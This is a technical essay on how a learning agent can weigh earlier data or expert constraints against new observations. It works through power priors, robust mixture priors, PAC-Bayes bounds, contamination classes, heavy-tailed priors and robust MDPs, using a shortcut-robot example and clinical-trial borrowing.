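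The most serious limit for a learning agent is that the theory assumes somebody else collected the data. An agent chooses what to try next based on what it has seen, and this can bias even the unconstrained estimate. Suppose a robot tries a route once, gives up if it fails, and tries once more if it succeeds. With a true success rate of 0.9, the observed frequency averages only 0.855, because a failure on the first try ends the trials before later successes can offset it. The difference between the two estimates then no longer measures the bias of the constraint alone. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* studies learners that choose their own data, in problems where the agent sees some information about its situation before each choice. Its algorithms adapt to an unknown amount of error in the agent's model of rewards, but they do not combine a constrained estimate of transition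 probabilities with an unconstrained one.

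## How much weight should experience from an earlier task get?

Suppose the shortcut robot previously worked in another building, where it took a similar shortcut 100 times and got through 90 times. If the two buildings are alike, that record is as informative as 100 new attempts. If they differ, the robot keeps choosing the route that suited the first building, because the old attempts outnumber the 20 new ones five to one. The designer needs a setting between trusting the old record fully and ignoring it.

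### Discounting old counts

A power prior provides such a setting. Ibrahim and Chen, who gave the method its standard form in 2000, raise the likelihood of the old data to a power $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi(p \mid D_0,\delta) \propto L(p \mid D_0)^{\delta}\,\pi_0(p),$$

where $D_0$ is the old data and $\pi_0$ is the prior the agent held before it saw any data. The logarithm of the likelihood has one term for each observation, so the power shrinks every old observation by the same factor. For transition counts, this just means multiplying the old counts by $\delta$ before adding the new ones. With a uniform start, 90 successes in 100 old attempts and 10 in 20 new ones, the robot's estimate is

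$$\frac{11+90\delta}{22+100\delta}.$$

That is 0.83 at a power of 1, 0.625 at 0.1 and 0.5 at 0. The robot switches to the safe route when the power is below 0.22.

A fixed power leaves some probability on every success rate, so new data can always overrule the old. If half of the new attempts succeed, the estimate falls below 0.7 after about 98 attempts at a power of 1, and after about 8 at a power of 0.1. With a badly chosen power, the robot therefore loses some reward, but it can still correct its estimate, which a false hard constraint would prevent.

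*Incorporating External Evidence in Reinforcement Learning via Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (Sunmola and Wyatt, 2008) applied the method to reinforcement learning. The agent watches a condition that gets worse through 49 stages, and at each step it either waits or intervenes. If it waits, the next stage is equally likely to be the current one or any of the worse ones. Over 20 runs, an agent that started with 500 old observations and a Beta(5, 1) prior on the power, which has a mean of 0.83, earned more than an agent that started with no old data.

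But Sunmola and Wyatt drew those 500 observations from the same dynamics that the agent then had to learn, so the best power was 1, and any discount could only discard useful information. The experiment shows that relevant experience helps, but it couldn't have shown harm from irrelevant experience. Sunmola and Wyatt also suggested a more cautious prior on the power, a mixture of a Beta distribution and a uniform one, with a weight that reflects how similar the two tasks are, but in the experiment they put all the weight on the Beta. They left open how to set the power before any new data arrive.

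### Letting the expert's constraints judge the old data

Sunmola's thesis proposed an answer four years later. If an expert has stated constraints on the new task, the agent can check the old data against them. For each state and action, the method works as follows:

1. Draw imaginary transitions that satisfy the constraints, and fit a Dirichlet distribution to them.
2. Turn the old data into a second Dirichlet distribution.
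3. Measure the distance between the two, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.
4. Use the result as the power.

Step 4 as written is backwards, because it would give no weight to old data that match perfectly. Sunmola reports powers close to 1 for good matches, so the experiments presumably used one minus the distance.

The main test was the maintenance task, whose machine has nine conditions. The agent received ten old observations for each condition, accurate for some conditions and wrong for others. It also received true constraints that small deteriorations are at least as likely as larger ones, and that in conditions 5 to 8 the machine stays in the same condition at least half the time. For comparison, Sunmola also computed the powers with imaginary data from the true dynamics, which no real agent could do. The table covers four of the nine conditions.

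| Condition | Chance of staying, old data | Chance of staying, truth | Power using the true dynamics | Power using the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

In conditions 1 and 2 the old data matched the truth exactly, yet the constraints gave them little weight. The misleading data for condition 5 broke both constraints but got a power of 0.70. This is probably because a constraint rules out some patterns without identifying the right one, so imaginary data that satisfy it may look quite unlike the truth. Ten observations also leave a Dirichlet distribution so broad that it overlaps with many others. Even the comparison with the true dynamics gave a power of 0.61 in condition 7, where the old data were badly wrong.

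Despite these odd weights, the agent with constraint-based powers learned significantly better than one that started from uniform counts. I would not rely much on the finer rankings, because they come from fifteen trials.

An agent with the power fixed at 1 beat the uniform start in one set of runs but not in the other, even though the sets differed only in the imaginary data, which that agent doesn't use.

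A false constraint does more damage. Suppose the expert's range of 0.85 to 0.95 is wrong for the new building, and the imaginary data drawn from it contain 90 successes in 100. The record from the other building also has 90 in 100, so it matches perfectly and gets a power of 1. After 10 successes in 20 new attempts, the estimate is 0.83 and the robot stays on the shortcut. Now suppose the old record had come from a building just like the new one, with 50 successes in 100. It would hardly overlap with the imaginary data, so its power would be below 0.0001 and the robot would discard the only accurate earlier information it had. The method therefore drops old data that would correct the expert's mistake. When it keeps old data that repeat the mistake, the estimate appears to rest on two independent sources, although the robot kept the record only because it agreed with the expert.

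Sunmola never tested a false constraint and left the study of harm from weaker similarity to future work. In an experiment on the small grid, however, the method wasted useful data. Equally weighted counts had helped the constrained learner on that grid, but the method gave them a power of 0 in every state.

Sunmola then tried a simpler method on that grid, adding the imaginary data to the agent's counts at full weight. This agent did slightly better than one with a hard constraint, though it was also given more detailed constraints. Imaginary counts also turn a hard constraint into a soft one that enough real data can outweigh, an advantage Sunmola didn't discuss. The designer controls how soon that happens by choosing the number of imaginary observations.

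### Learning the power from new data

A Bayesian agent can avoid relying on the expert by comparing the old data with new data. It can treat the power as another unknown, give it a prior and update it. According to *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023), as data accumulate, the power should approach 0 if the old and new data conflict and 1 if they are compatible.

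Ibrahim and Chen's original version multiplies $L(p \mid D_0)^\delta$ by a prior for $p$ and a prior for $\delta$. Branson, Spiegelhalter and Neuenschwander (2009), in *A note on the power prior*, showed that this way of estimating the power $\delta$ is inappropriate, because constant factors in the likelihood affect the result. Multiplying a likelihood by a constant $k$ normally makes no difference, because $k$ cancels in Bayes' rule. Here the factor becomes $k^\delta$, which changes with $\delta$ and so shifts the posterior towards larger or smaller powers.

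The effect can be large, as the robot's old record of 90 successes and 10 failures shows. The probability of one particular sequence with those counts is $p^{90}(1-p)^{10}$. The probability of getting 90 successes in any order is the same expression times $1.7\times10^{13}$, the number of possible orders. Both describe the same evidence about $p$. Suppose the new record is 18 successes in 20, the same success rate as the old one, and the prior on the power is uniform. The posterior mean of the power is about 0.03 with the first expression and 0.28 with the second. Ye, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, add that the original version tends in practice to push the power towards zero, so an analyst may discard most of the old data without meaning to.

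Yuyan Duan, Keying Ye and Eric Smith proposed a repair in 2006, the normalised power prior:

$$\pi(p,\delta \mid D_0) \propto \frac{L(p \mid D_0)^{\delta}\,\pi_0(p)}{C(\delta)}\,\pi_0(\delta), \qquad C(\delta)=\int L(p \mid D_0)^{\delta}\,\pi_0(p)\,dp.$$

Any constant now appears in both the numerator and $C(\delta)$, and cancels. *On the normalized power prior* (2020) describes the original error as a missing normalising constant that depends on the power. $C(\delta)$ has an exact formula for transition counts, but for more complicated models Ye and colleagues compute it at a grid of powers and interpolate. They also allow a separate power for each old dataset, which would suit a robot that has worked in several buildings. The missing constant doesn't affect an agent with a fixed power, as in Sunmola's thesis, because it is then the same for every value of $p$.

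With the corrected prior and a uniform start for the power, 10 successes in 20 new attempts lower the average power from 0.5 to 0.09. The robot estimates 0.59, so it takes the safe route. But a perfect match, 18 successes in 20, raises the average power only to 0.55.

More data would hardly raise the power. Pawel, Aust and colleagues prove in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) that, for normal data and approximately for counts of successes, a Beta($a, b$) prior on the power can at best become Beta($a + \tfrac12, b$), however much matching data arrive. If the prior is uniform, the posterior mean therefore never exceeds 0.6. With the Beta(5, 1) prior that Sunmola and Wyatt used, the mean could rise only from 0.83 to 0.85. In a real example, two trials of an antibiotic had success rates of 70.9% and 71.5%, yet the distribution of the power barely moved from its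 prior.

Pawel and colleagues suggest an intuitive reason. The power describes how much two datasets differ, so the agent has only two observations for estimating it, one per dataset, no matter how many trials each contains. Conflict can drive the power to zero, but only slowly. Even with unlimited new data, if the old and new estimates differ by three standard errors of the old one, the posterior for the power has only a slight peak, at around 0.1.

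One alternative they mention is to choose the single power that makes the new data most probable. For the robot, this power is 0 after 10 successes in 20 and 1 after 18 in 20, so the method can discard the earlier data entirely or pool it fully with the new data. However, the agent then ignores its uncertainty about the power.

### Borrowing patients from earlier trials

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients are scarce. A trial compares patients given a new treatment with a control group. If earlier trials gave their controls the same standard treatment, the new trial can borrow those results and recruit fewer people. But if patients or care have changed since then, the borrowed controls bias the comparison.

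Besides power priors, trial statisticians use robust mixture priors, which Heinz Schmidli and colleagues described in 2014. One part comes from the historical data, usually with an allowance for variation between trials, and the other is vague. This mixture has the same form as one for an expert's constraint, with old data in place of the expert's range. The next table compares a robust mixture with a learned power for the robot. The mixture puts 90% of its prior weight on the old record at full strength and 10% on a uniform distribution.

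| New record | Average learned power | Estimate with learned power | Mixture's weight on old record | Estimate with mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 20 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 14 in 20 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 18 in 20 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The mixture responds more strongly in both directions. Neither method works well with 14 successes in 20. That result is weak evidence of a change, so both estimates stay near 0.8 even if the true rate in the new building is 0.65.

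In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued nonbinding draft guidance on such methods, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance On Modernizing Statistical Methods For Clinical Trials* (2026), the draft covers borrowing from earlier controls, and from adults when the patients are children. The trial's protocol has to justify the prior and any borrowing, and evaluate how much influence the prior has. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that sponsors should work out a design's operating characteristics in advance, often by simulation. These are the probabilities of reaching right and wrong conclusions under different assumptions about the truth.

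The same exercise is useful for the robot. Suppose it makes 20 new attempts, combines them with the old record at a fixed power, and then chooses a route.

| Power | Chance of the wrong route if the true rate is 0.5 | Chance of the wrong route if the true rate is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

At full power, the 20 new attempts can't affect the decision, because even if all of them failed, the estimate would be 0.75 and the robot would still take the shortcut. A designer who ran this calculation first would see that the trial period was pointless. At a power of 0.1, the old record removes an error that was already rare but makes the opposite error six times as common.

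Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) quotes several supporters of the FDA's change, but also the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who worries that researchers could choose a prior that steers results towards the outcome they want. Requiring them to fix the prior before the trial limits this, but a sponsor could still choose favourable old data to base it on.

### Guarantees that hold for any prior

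Power priors and mixtures both determine how far to trust old knowledge by assuming a further prior, on the power or on the mixture weight. PAC-Bayes methods (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead use a bound, an upper limit on an estimate's error. The bound is lower when the prior is good, but it holds with high probability even if the prior is wrong.

Milani Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári (2012), in *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived such a bound for the value of a fixed policy, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows that policy. Their prior $\mu_0$ is a distribution over possible value functions. After seeing $n$ transitions, the agent may pick any other distribution $\mu$. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the average squared error of value functions drawn from $\mu$ is at most

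$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left\{\mathcal{R}_n(\mu) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\dfrac{c_2 n}{c_1 V_{\max}^2\,\eta} + \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)}{\dfrac{n}{c_1 V_{\max}^2}-1}} \;-\; \Gamma(\mu)\right\},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how quickly the process forgets its past. The three terms inside the braces have different jobs:

- The empirical term $\mathcal{R}_n$ measures fit. It is the average squared gap between a state's estimated value and the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next state.
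- The square root is the Bayesian term. It penalises distributions far from the prior, as measured by KL divergence, and shrinks as data accumulate.
- The variance term $\Gamma$ corrects for chance. When transitions are random, even the true value function leaves gaps, and this term subtracts them.

The guarantee doesn't help when a hard constraint gives the truth and everything near it zero prior probability. Any distribution concentrated near the truth then has infinite KL divergence from the prior, so the bound is valid but infinite, and it gives the agent no reason to move toward the truth. If the prior instead puts 5% of its weight on a broad distribution and the rest on the constraint, the divergence is at most 3 nats higher than it would be from the broad distribution alone.

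### Choosing the weight by minimising the bound

Milani Fard and colleagues used the bound to decide how much to trust a value function from an earlier task. They took a family of distributions with a parameter $\lambda$, which is in effect the power to which the prior is raised. Setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the new data, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. The agent picks the $\lambda$ that makes the bound smallest.

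They tried this on mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The prior came from a value function learned on the original problem with a very large sample. In each new version, the agent had 100 trajectories of five steps each. One version doubled the effect of the car's acceleration, which left the values similar to the old ones. Another replaced the reward for reaching the goal with one that fell as the car climbed, which made the old values badly misleading.

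The second problem used a simulator built from recordings of epileptic activity in slices of rat brain. The agent controlled electrical pulses meant to suppress seizures. The prior came from a policy of one pulse per second, and the new policies gave two pulses per second or none. The table shows the average squared error of each method.

| Test | New data only | Bayesian | PAC-Bayes | Average $\lambda$ |
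|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, stronger acceleration | 2.35 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1 |
| Mountain car, changed reward | 0.03 | 2.38 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Epilepsy, two pulses per second | 0.0044 | 0.0013 | 0.0022 | 0.62 |
| Epilepsy, no pulses | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

On mountain car, PAC-Bayes used the prior fully when it helped and nearly ignored it when it was misleading. With the misleading prior, the ordinary Bayesian estimate had about 80 times the error of an estimate from the new data alone. The epilepsy results are less clear-cut. PAC-Bayes fell between the other two methods both times, so an agent that knew whether to trust the prior would have done better. With no pulses, PAC-Bayes had an error 28% higher than if it had ignored the prior.

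These experiments provide limited evidence about false transition constraints because they did not test what happens when an agent's beliefs about its transitions are wrong. A value function combines rewards with transition probabilities, so old values can mislead an agent even when its transition probabilities are correct. In the misleading mountain-car test, the reward changed but the car moved exactly as before, so a prior on transition probabilities would still have been correct. The dynamics changed only in the test where the old values remained useful. In the epilepsy tests, only the policy changed.

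### How loose the bounds are

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ at the front of the bound is 25 for the epilepsy task, where $\gamma$ is 0.8, and 100 for mountain car, where it is 0.9. At 0.99, a common choice for longer tasks, it is 10,000. The square root shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the number of observations needed to offset that factor is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^4$. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, call such bounds practically vacuous at 0.99, meaning that the guaranteed limit is too high to be informative.

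A vacuous bound can still be useful for choosing $\lambda$. The factor at the front is the same for every $\lambda$, so it doesn't affect which $\lambda$ gives the smallest bound. But loose constants inside the square root bias the choice towards the prior, because they exaggerate the penalty for departing from it.

Zitouni and colleagues derive a tighter bound by working directly with the total reward of whole trajectories. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the policy's true value falls below its estimate by at most

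$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^{2H}}{1-\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\tau}{T}\left(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu_0)+\ln\frac{\sqrt2}{\eta}\right)}$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. Here $T$ is the number of trajectories, $H$ is their length, and $\rho$ is the distribution over policies that the agent chose after seeing the data. The mixing time $\tau$ is roughly the number of steps before the agent's starting point stops mattering. The required number of trajectories now grows only as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

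For example, if $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards are between 0 and 1, trajectories are long, the mixing time is 100 and the bracket equals 10, then 1,000 trajectories give a margin of about 7. This is informative because the largest possible total reward is 100. But the agent has to estimate the mixing time, and if the true value were 400, the correct margin would be 14. Zitouni and colleagues warn that an underestimate makes the bound overconfident, so they compute several estimates and keep the largest so far.

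They built the bound into a learning algorithm and tested it on four simulated robots. Its guarantees became tighter during training, and in one task they were informative within 100,000 steps. The algorithm earned about as much reward as the standard method it was based on. This is progress toward tighter bounds, but the prior in these tests was a running average of the agent's own earlier policies, so the tests don't show how the bound behaves when an expert supplies a false prior.

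Tighter mathematics also can't make up for missing data. Steier (2025) points out in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of guarantees of this kind, that when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, poor coverage of the relevant states can make guarantees vacuous however simple the problem is. If the robot's records contain no trips by the shortcut, neither a power prior nor a PAC-Bayes bound can show whether the expert was right.

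## What do robust-Bayes methods do when no single prior can be trusted?

Mixture priors, penalties and power priors all let new data overrule old knowledge, but each still commits the designer to a single prior, with a particular weight or tolerance. Robust Bayesian analysis instead uses a set of priors that all seem reasonable. The designer updates each of them by Bayes' rule and looks for conclusions that hold across the set. If the safe route is best under every posterior, the designer can choose it without knowing which prior was right. If the best action differs between posteriors, the data are not enough to determine the choice, and the designer needs a further rule to make it.

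### Contaminating the expert's prior

The standard set comes from Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*. An ε-contamination class contains every prior of the form

$$\pi = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\, q, \qquad q \in \mathcal{Q},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the prior elicited from the expert, $\varepsilon$ is the amount of error the designer thinks possible in it, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of allowed contaminations. Each member is a two-part mixture, like the priors that let data override a constraint, but the designer no longer has to choose the second part.

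When $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution, the range of posterior answers has a simple formula, which *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) sets out. Let $r(A)$ be the highest likelihood of any value in the set $A$, divided by the average likelihood under $\pi_0$. Write $\varepsilon^*$ for $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, $\Pi_0(A \mid x)$ for the posterior probability of $A$ under the expert's prior alone, and $A^c$ for everything outside $A$. Then the posterior probability of $A$ lies between

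$$\frac{\Pi_0(A\mid x)}{1+\varepsilon^* r(A^c)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\Pi_0(A\mid x)+\varepsilon^* r(A)}{1+\varepsilon^* r(A)}.$$

For the shortcut robot, let $\pi_0$ be uniform over the expert's range of 0.85 to 0.95 and let $\varepsilon$ be 5%. After 10 successes in 20 attempts, the record is about 5,300 times as probable under a success rate of 0.5 as under the expert's prior. The lower limit for the probability that the constraint is true is therefore $1/(1+0.0526\times5{,}278)$, or about 0.4%. The upper limit is 1 because the class, even if a designer adopts it to express doubt about the expert, includes priors whose contamination lies wholly inside the expert's range. Those priors give no probability to success rates outside that range.

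Before any data, the probability of the constraint ranged from 95% to 100% across the class. After twenty observations, it ranged from 0.4% to 100%. Statisticians call this dilation, which *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) defines as a posterior range wider than the prior range. It happens here because the data conflict with the expert. If 18 of the 20 observations had been successes, the probability would range from 96% to 100% across the same class.

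After 10 successes in 20 trials, the estimate of the success rate is just as unsettled and can be anything from 0.29 to 0.86. The low end comes from putting all the contamination at 0.25, a value that nobody has suggested and that the data make unlikely.

A smaller class can narrow the range, though not every restriction helps. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) derives the ranges when each contamination has a single peak. If the robot's contaminations must peak at 0.9, the lower limit for the constraint rises only to 0.8%, and the upper limit stays at 100% because a narrow peak at 0.9 is still inside the constraint. Banning contaminations inside the constraint doesn't help either, because the contamination could be placed at a success rate of zero, which a single success rules out, again leaving only the expert's prior.

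Every contamination in the class has to put some probability where the truth might be. Suppose the designer allows any contamination whose density is between 0.5 and 2 for every success rate from 0 to 1. The probability of the constraint then runs from about 0.7% to 2.6%, and every estimate is below 0.6, so every prior in the class leads to the safe route. This firm conclusion depends on the density bounds, which assume much more than "5% of my prior may be wrong".

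*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) limits the class of priors in another way, by keeping a single prior for one part of the problem and contaminating only the beliefs conditional on that part. This would suit a robot that can learn from its log how often the shortcut works overall but not how the failures divide between day and night. The robot could use a single prior for the overall rate and a set of priors for the division.

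### From a set to one answer

Most of Berger and Berliner's paper is about selecting a single prior from the class. They choose the one that gives the observed data the highest probability, which they call the Type-II maximum likelihood prior. In the robot's case, this prior puts the full 5% contamination at exactly 0.5. The constraint's probability is then 0.4%, and the estimate is 0.501.

That estimate is sensible, but the posterior is too narrow. It puts 99.6% of its probability on a success rate of exactly 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.10 for a robot that began with a flat prior. The method uses the data twice, once to place the contamination and again to update the resulting prior. If the robot had succeeded 18 times in 20, the contamination would have moved to 0.9, and the prior would have included no doubt about the expert. Berger and Berliner also consider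 smoother classes, in which the complete prior must have a single peak, so the contamination can't be concentrated on one point far from the expert's range.

A designer can also choose an action directly, without choosing a prior. The gamma-minimax rule, named after the letter $\Gamma$ for the set of priors, picks the action whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) distinguishes two versions. In the original, the statistician fixes a complete procedure before seeing data and judges it by its average loss over possible datasets. For the class with every contamination, this means minimising 95% of the average loss under the expert's prior plus 5% of the worst-case loss, which is closely related to the capped estimates of Hodges and Lehmann. In the conditional version, the statistician sees the data first and then compares actions by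 their worst expected loss across the posteriors.

Under the conditional version, the robot tries the shortcut on its first trip, because the lowest expected success rate in the class is $0.95\times0.9$, or 0.855, which is above the safe route's 0.7. After 3 successes in 6 attempts, the lowest estimate is 0.66 and the robot switches to the safe route, two attempts earlier than under the 95% mixture prior. After 20 attempts, the estimates range from 0.29 to 0.86, so the shortcut's reliability remains uncertain, but the choice is still clear because the lowest estimate is far below 0.7.

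The original gamma-minimax approach is much harder to work with. According to *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016), gamma-minimax procedures attracted few followers in the 1980s and early 1990s because it is difficult to establish whether a given procedure is gamma-minimax.

### Priors with heavy tails

Some priors lose influence when the data strongly conflict with them, even without a set of priors or a second mixture component. Whether a prior does so depends on its tails, meaning how quickly its density falls far from the centre.

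Suppose a normal prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a measurement $x$ has normal error with the same standard deviation. The posterior mean is $x/2$, however large $x$ is, so a measurement of 10 gives an estimate of 5, which neither the prior nor the data support. The strength with which a prior pulls the estimate toward 0 equals the slope of its log density, which for a normal prior grows in proportion to the distance from 0. The density of a Cauchy prior with scale 1 falls only as the inverse square of the distance, and the slope of its log density at distance $d$ is $2d/(1+d^2)$, which shrinks once $d$ is above 1. With the Cauchy prior, a measurement of 3 gives an estimate of about 2.3, and a measurement of 10 gives about 9.8.

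In 1973, Dawid gave conditions under which a conflict between the prior and the data is resolved by rejecting one in favour of the other. Roughly, the posterior follows the data if the prior has a heavier tail than the data's errors. If the errors have the heavier tail, the observation is discounted as an outlier and the posterior stays close to the prior.

The shortcut robot can use a heavy-tailed prior on the log-odds of success, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which can take any value. A normal prior and a heavy-tailed Cauchy prior can both be centred on a success rate of 0.9 and give the expert's range a probability of 95%. The expert is unlikely to have stated anything that would distinguish between them. After 10 successes in 20 attempts, the normal prior gives an estimate of about 0.84 and the robot stays on the shortcut, while the Cauchy prior gives an estimate of about 0.56.

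Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi argue that in clinical trials, prior information may be substantial about the location and spread of a quantity but is very weak about the tails, which determine the outcome when prior and data conflict. They call conjugate priors with light tails "dogmatic". People usually choose such priors for convenience, which with transition counts leads them to the Beta and Dirichlet distributions.

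The theory doesn't reach far into reinforcement learning. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews results for single and multiple location parameters and for scale parameters, but says these do not begin to address models as complex as those in routine use. For a scale parameter, even the rejected source can keep some influence as the conflict grows without limit. *Robustness Against Conflicting Prior Information in Regression* (Gagnon) later extended the study to regression. An MDP with hundreds of linked transition probabilities is a different kind of model from any of these.

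Unlike heavy tails, which weaken the prior, a tempered posterior weakens the data by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1 before multiplying it by the prior. It is a form of generalised Bayes, a family of methods that guard against a wrong likelihood. *Robust Bayes-Like Estimation* (2017) replaces the ordinary posterior because it is not robust when the model is misspecified. *General Robust Bayes Pseudo-Posterior* (2017) uses another member of the family, with a setting $\alpha$ that is 0 for ordinary Bayes. In simulations where 5% to 20% of the data were contaminated, the ordinary estimate moved away from the true density, and an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 came closest to it at moderate contamination and sample sizes. None of these methods corrects a wrong prior. If the robot holds the expert's Beta(244, 28) prior and tempers with $\eta = 0.5$, its 20 attempts count as 10, its estimate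 is 0.88 instead of 0.87, and it needs about 540 attempts instead of 270 to leave the shortcut. Tempering also can't move an estimate outside a hard constraint.

### Planning against the worst transition probabilities

In a larger MDP, the agent has to carry its doubt about transition probabilities through a sequence of choices. A robust MDP does this by giving each state and action an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of possible transition probabilities. The agent then plans as if an opponent, conventionally called nature, picked the worst member of each set. The Bellman equation gains a minimum inside its maximum:

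$$\hat v(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\hat v(s') \Big].$$

The agent can solve this by repeated substitution, as it would the ordinary equation. The result $\hat v$ is a lower bound on the policy's true value if the real transition probabilities lie in the sets.

If the shortcut robot uses the expert's range as its set, it values the shortcut at 0.85 and takes it. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) allows for vaguer knowledge by using nested sets, each with its own level of confidence. The agent plans for the worst distribution consistent with those levels, a problem that reduces to a standard robust MDP. Suppose the designer is 95% sure of the expert's range and certain only that the rate is between 0 and 1. The possible distributions then form a contamination class, as before, and the shortcut's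 worst expected reward is $0.95\times0.85 + 0.05\times0$, or about 0.81.

The equation treats each state and action separately, a property called rectangularity. Its worst case can therefore include ten corridors that are all as bad as possible at once, even if nobody believes they could all be bad together. This makes rectangular sets pessimistic, but for general sets the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

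### Building the sets from a posterior

A designer with no expert can derive the sets from data. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, start from the guarantee that the designer wants. Given a posterior over environments, the percentile criterion looks for the policy with the highest value $y$ such that

$$\Pr\big[\text{return of the policy} \ge y \,\big|\, \text{data}\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

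With $\delta = 0.05$, the policy falls short of $y$ in 5% of the environments drawn from the posterior. Finding the best policy is again NP-hard, and robust MDPs provide an approximation.

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, build each set from a Bayesian credible region, a region that contains the unknown value with a stated posterior probability:

1. Draw many environments from the posterior, and average their transition probabilities for the state and action.
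2. Measure how far each draw is from that average, by summing the absolute differences.
3. Choose the smallest radius that leaves out at most a fraction $\delta/(SA)$ of the draws, where $SA$ is the number of state-action pairs.

Dividing $\delta$ by $SA$ ensures that all the sets hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a robot with a flat prior and 10 successes in 20 attempts, the 95% set runs from 0.30 to 0.70.

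Credible regions can be more cautious than necessary, since their bound holds for every possible policy and value function, while the agent needs one only for the policy it will use. Petrik and Russell's second method alternates between solving the robust MDP and fitting the sets to the resulting value functions. They tested both methods on a single action with five possible next states, worth 1 to 5. The target was 95% confidence, which allows a method to overstate the value up to 5% of the time. The credible regions never overstated it, so they were more cautious than the target required, and the fitted sets did so 5% of the time. In complete MDPs, however, even the fitted sets never overstated the value.

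In *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) remove more of the slack by changing the shape of the sets. Uncertainty about which of two equally valuable states comes next does not lower the guaranteed return, so they make each set narrow in the direction where values differ and let it be wide elsewhere. The table shows how far the guaranteed return fell below the best return under the average model, as a fraction of that best return. The last column uses sets whose guarantees need no prior.

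| Task | Posterior, uniform shape | Posterior, optimised shape | No prior, optimised shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 1.05 |
| Population control | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Cart and pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.77 |

The optimised shapes clearly give tighter guarantees at the same nominal confidence, and a posterior gives tighter ones than data alone. But both quantities in the score come from the agent's own model, not from the return in the real environment, so a confident false prior would score very well.

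### When a false prior has shaped the set

Suppose the shortcut robot treats the expert's range as certain. After 100 attempts, half of them successful, its average model gives a success probability of 0.853, and its worst case is 0.85. Its score on Behzadian and colleagues' measure is therefore below 0.01. Planning for the worst case changes nothing, because the set contains only values that the false prior permits.

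Petrik and Russell state explicitly that in a Bayesian guarantee, the environment is random and the probability is conditional on the data. A 95% guarantee is therefore an average over environments drawn from the posterior. Their single-action tests drew the true environment from the agent's own prior, so they could not show what happens when the prior is false. Behzadian and colleagues allow a prior to rule out some transitions, which they then exclude from every member of the set. If the prior is wrong about one of these transitions, even the worst case in the set will not include it.

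Soft priors cause a milder version of the same fault. With the expert's Beta(244, 28) prior, 10 successes in 20 produce a 95% set from about 0.83 to 0.91, so the robot treats 0.83 as a guaranteed minimum. The 95% mixture prior gives a set close to the flat prior's 0.30 to 0.70, because after the same data its posterior puts little weight on the expert's prior. The designer therefore has to make the prior robust before drawing a set from the posterior.

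Another solution, shown in the last column of the table, is to use a bound derived from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true value. The bound holds for any true success rate. At 95% confidence, it gives the robot a set from about 0.17 to 0.83, whatever the expert said. That is about 65% wider than a flat prior's set at 20 observations, and the gap grows when there are many possible next states because the radius increases with their number.

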